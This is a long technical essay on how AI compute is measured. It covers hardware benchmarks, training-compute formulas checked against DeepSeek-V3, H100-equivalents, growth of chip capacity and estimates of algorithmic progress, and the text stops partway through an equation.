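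MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long it takes to train a model to a given level of quality. Each test specifies the model, the dataset and the quality level, but not the number of operations. Entrants can choose the number of chips, the number format and much of the software. If 8-bit arithmetic makes each step faster but the model then needs more steps, the score reflects both effects, whereas a count of operations per second would miss the extra steps. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on AI hardware, suggests tests from MLCommons as an alternative to peak ratings, because peak ratings ignore the time lost to communication between chips and to imperfect software.

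Time to train measures the performance of a whole system, though, and doubling the number of chips rarely halves it. Chipmakers also tune their entries heavily, so an ordinary developer may get slower times on the same hardware. Because MLCommons replaces its tests as models change, the scores do not form a continuous series like Linpack's, which goes back to 1993.

Operators running a finished model usually care about tokens per second, or tokens per second per dollar. These figures are comparable only between systems running the same model, with the same prompt and reply lengths and the same limit on how long a user waits. The waiting limit matters a lot. In 2022, NVIDIA projected that H100s would run a chatbot with 530 billion parameters up to 30 times faster than A100s, although peak throughput had risen only 3.2-fold, or 6.4-fold with the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. With a one-second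 limit, the projection used a batch of 60 on the H100s and 4 on the A100s. With a limit of 1.5 or 2 seconds, the batches were 64 and 8. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 seconds therefore cut the H100s' advantage in batch size from fifteenfold to eightfold.

Energy efficiency is measured in operations per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt. The Green500, a companion to the TOP500, ranks machines by this figure on Linpack, so all of them are compared on the same task and at the same precision. KAIROS, a small French system, led in June 2026 with 73 billion operations per joule, ahead of El Capitan with 61 billion and LineShine with 52 billion. Dividing the H100's 16-bit peak by its 700-watt limit gives 1,400 billion, about nineteen times KAIROS's figure. Most of that difference comes from the number format, because the same calculation with the H100's 64-bit peak gives 96 billion. The rest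 comes from the gap between peak and measured speed, and from the power a complete machine uses outside its GPUs.

### One figure or a profile for each design

Forecasters mostly still use peak FLOP/s. In 2026 a group of researchers proposed replacing the single trend line for all AI chips with a separate one for each type of design, tracking whatever currently limits that design. Their main reason is that designs are diverging. Groq's processor, for example, keeps a model's weights in fast on-chip memory and reads them at about 150 TB/s, some 45 times the H100's rate. It has no separate memory chips, so a chart of bandwidth to such memory would show it at zero. However, on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model has to be spread over a great many of these processors.

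Under the proposal, analysts would keep a profile of each type of chip, recording its constraints in design, manufacturing and use. For Groq, the profile would include the cost and density of on-chip memory. For Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a silicon wafer, it would include how many of them TSMC can manufacture. For GPUs, the main constraint listed would be low utilisation. Analysts would then estimate what happens when a constraint eases. For example, Nvidia has planned systems in which one group of GPUs processes prompts, which is limited by arithmetic, and another generates replies, which is limited by memory. Such a system can serve more users without changing any chip's peak FLOP/s.

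The case for a single figure is practical. Chipmakers publish peak throughput for nearly every chip, so analysts can compare products that nobody has tested side by side. They can also add up the capacity of a whole fleet, which they can't do with a set of profiles. Epoch AI acknowledges that real workloads reach only part of the peak, but defends the peak figure as an upper bound and a common basis for comparing chips across generations. Even the proposal's supporters expect GPUs to remain dominant until about 2028, which limits the error from a single trend line until then. They have not yet published a detailed method.

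Regulators also need a number they can write into a rule, and the history of American export controls shows how hard it is to choose one. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) traces three official formulas since 1991, each with a different correction for the width of the numbers. The current one, Total Processing Performance, multiplies the dense rate in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as wide. The rules also set a threshold for the bandwidth of separate memory chips, and a design like Groq's will always fall below it because it has no such chips.

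Hawkins and Vuduc want to keep a single measure but put it on a firmer basis, by counting bits of information instead of operations. They treat a calculation as a communication channel and measure how much its output reveals about its input. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ the output, this quantity, the mutual information, is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input beforehand and $H(X \mid Y)$ the uncertainty left once the output is known, both in bits. A chip's rating would be the highest value any mix of inputs can produce, multiplied by the number of calculations per second. A comparison of two numbers earns at most one bit, since it has only two possible outcomes. Multiplying by a zero whose position is known in advance earns nothing, so a sparse rating would lose its advantage.

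This would settle the disputes over formats and sparsity, but the rating would still be a maximum that memory can keep a program from reaching. The number of bits also doesn't measure usefulness. If a model works equally well with 4-bit and 16-bit weights, its owner gains from the faster 4-bit arithmetic, but a measure that scales with width counts each 4-bit operation as only a quarter of a 16-bit one.

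The roofline formula can predict much about a GPU's achieved throughput from two published numbers, peak throughput in a named dense format and memory bandwidth. For the H100, it predicts both the high arithmetic rate in large matrix multiplications and the 0.3% of peak the chip reaches when generating text for a single user. Separate performance profiles would add little until other kinds of chips do a substantial share of the work. That is most likely to happen first in inference, where memory speed matters most and peak FLOP/s would understate what a processor like Groq's can do.

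## Counting the compute of a training run and of a fleet of chips

An analyst outside a company can estimate training compute in two ways. One uses the model's number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The other uses the number of chips, how long they ran and the fraction of their peak throughput they achieved. When a developer publishes the inputs for both methods, analysts can compare the two estimates.

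### Counting from the model

For a language model, the usual formula is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOPs, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations that training spends on each parameter for each token. Take a single weight. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the chip does one multiply-add with the weight and its input, which counts as two operations. In the backward pass, the chip works out how a small change to each weight would change the loss. It goes through the layers in reverse, carrying an error signal from each layer to the one before, and the weight takes part in two calculations:

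1. The chip multiplies the error signal by the weight's input and adds the product to a total, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weight.
2. The chip multiplies the error signal by the weight itself and adds the product to another total, which gives the error signal for the layer before.

These are two more multiply-adds, or four operations, so the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Adjusting the weight adds very little compute, because it happens once per batch and a batch can hold millions of tokens. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so inference takes about $2N$ operations per token.

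For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives $3.15\times10^{23}$ FLOPs.

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the network compares each token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text, so the formula underestimates the total for models trained on long documents. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them in the backward pass. Analysts usually don't count this repeated work because it doesn't improve the model.

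### Counting from the hardware

The second formula multiplies four quantities:

$$C = n \times t \times P \times U$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ the running time in seconds, $P$ the peak throughput of one chip and $U$ the utilisation. Outsiders can sometimes learn $n$ and $t$ from company statements, and $P$ is on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to find out. Large training runs commonly reach between 30% and 50% of the 16-bit peak, but the share depends on the model, the links between chips and the skill of the engineers. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by $6N$ and dividing by the peak, so a published figure often already relies on the first formula.

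### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas for DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024. The model is a "mixture of experts". Many of its layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, the experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and the main stage of training, called pre-training, used 14.8 trillion tokens. A parameter that a token skips costs no arithmetic, so $N$ is the active number:

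$$6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit and 8-bit throughput. Dividing the operations by the GPU-seconds gives the rate that each chip achieved:

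$$\frac{3.29\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}}{2.664\times10^{6}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s}} \approx 343\ \text{TFLOP/s}$$

That is 35% of the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, but only 17% of its 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic and kept more sensitive steps in wider formats, so neither peak is exactly right. An analyst can use either peak, provided the utilisation is calculated against the same one. An analyst who knew only the GPU-hours and applied a typical 35% utilisation to the 8-bit peak would have estimated $6.6\times10^{24}$ FLOPs, twice the figure from the first formula.

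Counting attention would raise all these numbers a little. For a model of this shape, trained mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, attention adds roughly an eighth to the arithmetic, which would bring utilisation to about 39% of the 16-bit peak.

A utilisation of 35% is ordinary, so the published hours were enough to process the published tokens. The comparison can't prove that either number is true, because a company that halved both would get the same utilisation. But it can reveal large errors, such as using all 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion. That would give $6\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, which would require each chip to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak.

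### What the total leaves out

DeepSeek-AI estimated that the full training cost 5.576 million dollars, assuming GPUs rent for 2 dollars an hour. The training used 2.788 million GPU-hours for pre-training, for extending the length of text the model can handle, and for post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason and took 5,000 of those hours. The company stated that the dollar figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model.

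The $6ND$ estimate also leaves out compute spent on failed runs, because $D$ counts only the tokens behind the final model. If a developer returns to an earlier saved version and repeats part of the training, the discarded work isn't counted. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training favours the ones that score well, has to be counted separately. Each token takes $2N$ operations to generate and another $6N$ if the developer trains on it. Generating text also uses more chip-hours per operation than pre-training, because the arithmetic units sit idle while data is read from memory. If compute is estimated from chip-hours using the utilisation of pre-training for the whole run, the estimate will be too high.

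The same applies to synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of DeepSeek-V3's active size would take $7.4\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, about 2% of its pre-training compute. The share could be far higher if a much larger model wrote the text, or if many drafts were rejected for each one kept. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of a model in the company's R1 series, and the 2.788 million GPU-hours don't include that model's training.

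The right total depends on the purpose. A scaling law needs only the compute of the final run, but an estimate of what a competitor would need to develop such a model has to include the compute used for research. For the second purpose, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a dataset estimating how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

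### When the developer publishes nothing

Most leading developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, which leaves the hardware formula with guesses in it. Suppose outsiders know only that a company owns 100,000 H100s and has just released a model. Plausible guesses for the rest might be:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for the run | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
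| Achieved rate per chip | 250 TFLOP/s | 700 TFLOP/s |
| Training compute | $6\times10^{25}$ FLOPs | $7\times10^{26}$ FLOPs |

The high rate is 35% of the 8-bit peak, and the low rate is 25% of the 16-bit peak. The two totals differ by a factor of eleven, so an estimate in the middle could be wrong by a factor of about three either way. An error that large is possible, but only if all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. The range is even wider for an analyst who doesn't know which chips the company used.

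An error of this size matters a great deal for one model, for instance when a law sets a threshold in FLOPs, but less for a long trend. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Over six years, a threefold error in the last model's compute would change an annual growth factor of 5 only to 4.2 or 6.

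The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, some 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 a year earlier, about five years after GPT-3, so training compute grew a little over fourfold a year between these two models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for training compute since 2010.

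A fivefold trend would have put the largest run of mid-2026 at about $2.5\times10^{27}$ FLOPs, but nobody outside the laboratories could identify a run that large. Growth may have slowed, developers may have moved their compute into reinforcement learning and experiments, or they may have stopped disclosing how large their runs are. I would not infer a slowdown, since the largest known run depends on disclosure as well as on size.

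Estimates that fill gaps in the compute data by working backward from a model's benchmark scores are unsuitable for measuring software progress. An analyst can infer how much compute a model needed to reach its scores only by assuming how efficient its training was, and any measure of software progress based on that estimate will reproduce the assumption.

### H100-equivalents

To count the computing power of a company or of the world, analysts have to add up different kinds of chips. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is usually a chip's peak throughput in a stated number format divided by that of an H100. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 counts as 0.32 and a B200 as 2.3.

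The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 15 million H100s could in principle do the computation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in eleven minutes and for Grok 4's training in a little over a day.

Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for differences in power between chips, which a plain count misses. In the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, called TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in one quarter, while their total computing power had doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

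But no single conversion rate holds for every kind of work. Nvidia's Rubin, set against the H100, shows how far the rates can spread:

| What limits the work | H100 | Rubin | One Rubin in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic, dedicated circuits | 67 TFLOP/s | 33 TFLOP/s | 0.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 6.6 |
| Dense arithmetic in the fastest format | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 35,000 TFLOP/s | 18 |

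The last row compares 8-bit with 4-bit numbers, so it applies only to a model that works equally well in both. The middle row is the best guide for a chatbot that writes one reply at a time.

A system's throughput also depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites results that MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system with 72 GPUs. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. A buyer who wants fast replies and one who wants cheap replies would therefore judge its advantage over an older system differently.

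*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index uses Nvidia's newer GB300 as its unit instead of the H100.

### New sales, total stock and the kind of work

Two Epoch AI estimates, published within three weeks of each other in late 2026, seem to describe very different rates of growth. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

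The estimates differ in two ways. Juniewicz and You measured a flow, the chips sold each quarter, while Li measured a stock, all the chips sold to date. Juniewicz and You also measured arithmetic, while Li used the new index to measure how much agent work the chips could do.

In Li's analysis, the total stock of chips grew 2.6-fold over the same year when measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Nearly all of the gap between 2.5 and 4.6 therefore comes from measuring agent work instead of arithmetic, which raises the growth rate from 2.6 to 4.6 for the same chips and year. Counting the total stock instead of new sales raises it only from 2.5 to 2.6.

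The first step is so small because, when sales grow steadily, the total sold soon grows at nearly the same rate. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they run 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, and the total sold to date runs 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. The total grows by factors of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6, falling toward the growth rate of sales. The two rates diverge when sales suddenly speed up or slow down. Sales sped up around 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. An older estimate from Epoch AI, that the world's total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, covers a period that includes this surge.

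It is unclear whether sales are still slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant, and that any apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin chips by its quarter ending in July 2026.

Agent capacity grew faster largely because of the newer chips. An agent working on a long task accumulates a long record of text, files and tool outputs, so memory size, bandwidth and fast links between chips matter a lot, and newer systems have improved all of these. The 4.6 figure covers only one year, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Even with this growth, Epoch AI expected in May 2026 that demand would soon exceed supply, especially for agents with long contexts.

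Either 2.5 or 2.6 is the better starting point for forecasting training runs. For forecasting how many agents the world can run, 4.6 is closer to what happened in the past year. None of these figures includes gains from better software.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, based on the prices of single chips. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues covers 500 whole AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The supercomputers' performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost doubled every year. FLOP/s per dollar therefore rose about 26% a year, doubling every three years.

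The growth in price-performance is a small difference between two fast trends, so a small error in either trend changes it a lot. If performance had doubled every eight months instead of nine, price-performance would have doubled every two years. If performance had doubled every ten months, price-performance would have taken five years to double. The system-level figure is compatible with the older one for chips, and I don't think the data can show which is more accurate.

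Pilz and colleagues report that the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and a hardware cost of 7 billion dollars, or 35,000 dollars per chip. If each chip had the H100's peak 16-bit performance, a dollar bought about 28 billion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's figure for a later site, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, is 35 billion dollars for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 50,000 dollars each. The Colossus figure covers only hardware, while the New Carlisle figure covers the capital cost of the whole site, so the difference does not show that computing became more expensive.

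Either rate of price-performance leaves most of the growth in training compute unexplained. If training compute rises fivefold a year and a dollar buys 26% more compute each year, the other factor of four has to come from bigger budgets, longer runs, higher utilisation and narrower number formats. Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Once that share reached 100%, frontier training compute could keep outgrowing the supply of chips only if runs got longer or more efficient. Epoch AI notes that making the supply grow faster would be hard, with capital spending on AI already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

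## Algorithmic progress as compute saved

Suppose a developer trains a model with an old method and compute $C$. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor $f$ for which the new method with compute $C/f$ matches the old method with compute $C$. If the new method needs a quarter of the compute for the same performance, its gain is 4. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain:

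$$C_{\text{eff}} = f \times C$$

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOPs using method A. A year later, it trains another with $5\times10^{25}$ FLOPs using method B, which has a gain of 3 over A. The second run has an effective compute of $1.5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, because method A would have needed that much to do as well. Effective compute has grown 15-fold, fivefold from more physical compute and threefold from the better method. These figures depend on using method A as the reference. Measured against method B, the second run's effective compute is its physical $5\times10^{25}$ FLOPs and the first run's is a third of $10^{25}$, but the ratio between them is still 15.

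The gain can also be defined in the opposite direction, as the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this definition to compare improvements made after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. These improvements help with different tasks, so their benefits have no natural common unit. Most of the improvements surveyed raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. The two definitions give the same number only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which not all methods do.

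Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It includes gains from both better training data and better code.

### Training old and new methods side by side

The most direct way to measure an algorithmic gain is to train models with the old and new methods and count the operations each needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each reached that accuracy. They calculated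 the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed up to that point.

EfficientNet, a network from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced an 11-fold gain over the same period.

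Even this measurement depended on small choices. The factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of the 90 passes, when it had reached 78.8% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the adjustments to the later networks' weights shrank during training. This barely affected final accuracy, but it often made a network look two to four times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.

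Rates were very different for other tasks. The compute needed for one translation benchmark fell 61-fold in three years. It fell eightfold in about a year for the board game Go and fivefold in two months for the video game Dota, though in each game the improvement came mainly from a single research group.

Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress, because it measures efficiency gains only after someone first reaches a capability. AlexNet was a large advance over earlier methods, but nobody knows how much compute those methods would have needed to match it, so the 44-fold saving doesn't include that advance. They also made an early estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition. They called this estimate speculative. It applies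 a saving measured at AlexNet's level of performance to much larger systems doing other tasks.

### A scaling law with a time term

Researchers can afford to retrain small image networks, but only the richest laboratories could train a modern language model with 2012 methods to see how much compute it would take. Later researchers therefore worked mostly from published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiled data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's publication date, parameter count, number of training tokens, and loss on one of three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank.

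They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which splits the loss above the floor into a part due to having too few parameters and a part due to having too little data. Then they let both parts shrink with the calendar:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\mu t} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the time in years since a reference date. $E$ is the floor, and the other constants come from the fit. At the reference date both exponentials equal 1, which leaves the ordinary scaling law. In later years a model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Its effective data, for instance, is $D\,e^{(\gamma/\beta)t}$, which doubles in a time of

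$$T_D = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\ln 2$$

Effective parameters have a doubling time $T_N$ of the same form. Because training compute is about $6ND$, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add to give the growth rate of effective compute, so $1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D$. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

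Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and now lists the estimate as 3-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64.

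In the same paper, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and reached a much-quoted estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from better software, alongside roughly a millionfold growth in physical compute. They called the extrapolation naive because they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. If the compute needed halved every 8.4 months for nine years, the gain would be about 7,400-fold. The larger figure comes from the slightly faster rate of the ten pooled versions.

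They also estimated the gain from the transformer, the 2017 network design that almost all later language models build on. It lowered the part of the loss above the floor by only 4.6%, but because loss falls so slowly with compute, this was a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46. That is nearly two years of progress at the average pace of the period.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain, which economists use as a measure of technology. The contribution of compute has to be subtracted first, and Ho and colleagues warned that it was hard to measure because developers had adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time.

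### Whitfill's objection

The equation of Ho and colleagues makes software quality depend on the date alone, as if every laboratory were equally good in any given month. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed what can go wrong when laboratories differ. Leaving out the parameter term and the floor for simplicity, and taking logarithms, the true relationship is

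$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \gamma t - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a laboratory's advantage over the average method of its time. Nobody outside observes $\varepsilon$, so the fit leaves it out. The rate of progress is $\gamma/\beta$, and leaving out $\varepsilon$ distorts both numbers if it is related to how much data a laboratory uses.

The distortion can go in either direction. If laboratories with more data and compute also have better methods, the fit attributes the effect of the methods to scale. This makes $\beta$ too large and $\gamma$ too small, so the estimate of progress is too low. If a laboratory with better methods can lead the market with a modest dataset and sees no reason to buy a bigger one, the estimate is too high. Whitfill considered both patterns plausible.

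Whitfill then simulated data with a true progress rate of 45% a year. The usual fit gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between laboratories' data and their hidden advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

Controlled experiments suggest that the published rate may be too high. When the method stays the same and only the scale changes, $\beta$ is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit put it near 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by $\beta$, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the experimental value is right, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, a compute saving of about 10% a year.

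Whitfill offered the factor of nine only as a first pass, and it probably overstates the problem. Ho and colleagues usually fitted their equation without the floor $E$, which their data could not determine, whereas the experiments included one. Removing the floor makes an exponent much smaller even when nothing else changes, as the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents shows. So some of the gap comes from this difference in fitting rather than from laboratories' choices. Ho still called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

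Whitfill's preferred remedy is experiments that randomly assign compute or methods. Failing that, an analyst needs something that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing the quality of their methods.

### Estimates from capability scores

By 2025 Ho had a second estimate, with different co-authors and a different design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced loss with a capability index, one number per model inferred from its scores on many tests, and related it to training compute $F$:

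$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, and $b$ is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated $k$ from twelve of Meta's models, four each from the LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Within a family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. They then worked out $b$ for the models at the frontier of capability and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The saving in compute is

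$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

or about sixfold a year. They left out models they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model, because a distilled model's own training run understates the compute behind it.

This design answers part of Whitfill's objection, since software differences within a family should be small and cannot be mistaken for an effect of scale. But the estimate depends entirely on twelve models from one company. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold saving each year and the LLaMA 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With uncertainty within each family included, the range is 1 to 50. Because $k$ divides the exponent, a modest error in $k$ produces a large error in the rate.

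The researchers also tracked the models with the most efficient software at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. By this measure, the compute saving was about ninefold a year.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, took a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher chose a series of capability levels and, for each, found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line fell 16-fold a year, and an average of the lines, weighted by Scher's judgement, fell about 60-fold a year. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of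 2 to 200.

The title's "catch-up" means reaching a capability that somebody else already has. Followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable, and they can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. Scher therefore saw no reason to exclude distilled models. The figure of 60-fold a year is less surprising under this definition, and it doesn't mean that the leaders' own methods improved 60-fold.

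Trend lines fitted to a few points over a short period can produce absurd rates. Epoch AI notes that one of Scher's capability levels gave a rate of about 30,000-fold a year. It also compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, performed similarly and used around five times as much training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to $5^{12}$, or more than 240 million-fold, in a year.

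A critic replied that Scher's result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause, but pointed out that removing them had still changed the average considerably. The median is therefore the safer figure. The critic's point that catching up with an inefficient leader is easier than catching up with an efficient one still holds, and a single average describes neither case.

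Part of the apparent saving in training compute in Scher's numbers also comes from using more inference compute, because the scores for reasoning models are from their highest effort setting.

### Estimates from prices

Algorithmic progress can be estimated from the cost of running a model, without knowing how the model was trained. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, for dates between April 2024 and October 2025. Counting the whole benchmark matters because reasoning models often have cheap tokens but use many of them. Earlier studies of price per token alone had found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year.

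The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep only the models that no earlier model beat on both score and price.
2. Estimate how fast the price of a given score fell. It was 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems.
3. Repeat this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. The declines were 4.6-fold and 4.7-fold.
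4. Divide by the fall in hardware prices. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the same performance cost 30% less each year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43.

For the science questions, the result is

$$\frac{4.6}{1.43} \approx 3.2$$

and for the mathematics problems it is 3.3. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 and from 1.4 to 8. The hardware assumption makes little difference. With the 26% annual improvement in performance per dollar that Pilz and colleagues found for whole supercomputers, both results would be about 3.7.

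Choosing the best models in step 1 matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted figures dropped to 0.85 and 1.9. A figure below 1 means that a given score became more expensive. They attribute the weaker trend partly to models whose developers had other goals, such as speed. The rate also depended on the level of performance. Before adjusting for hardware, and with proprietary models included, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest bracket of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

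Prices depend on more than software, so the adjustments for competition and hardware are necessary. Hernandez and Brown reported an extreme case, from a contest to train image networks at low cost, in which the cost of reaching a set accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips contributed much of the rest.

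Even after the adjustments, the threefold figure is about running models, while the estimates from loss and capability scores are about training them. The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. For example, training LLaMA-3 8B on extra text made it cheap to run, which a price-based measure counts as progress, but a measure of training compute counts that extra training as waste.

### Shared methods and developers' own

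Whitfill's objection assumes that some laboratories have much better methods than others in the same year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their equation gives each source of performance its own term:

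$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

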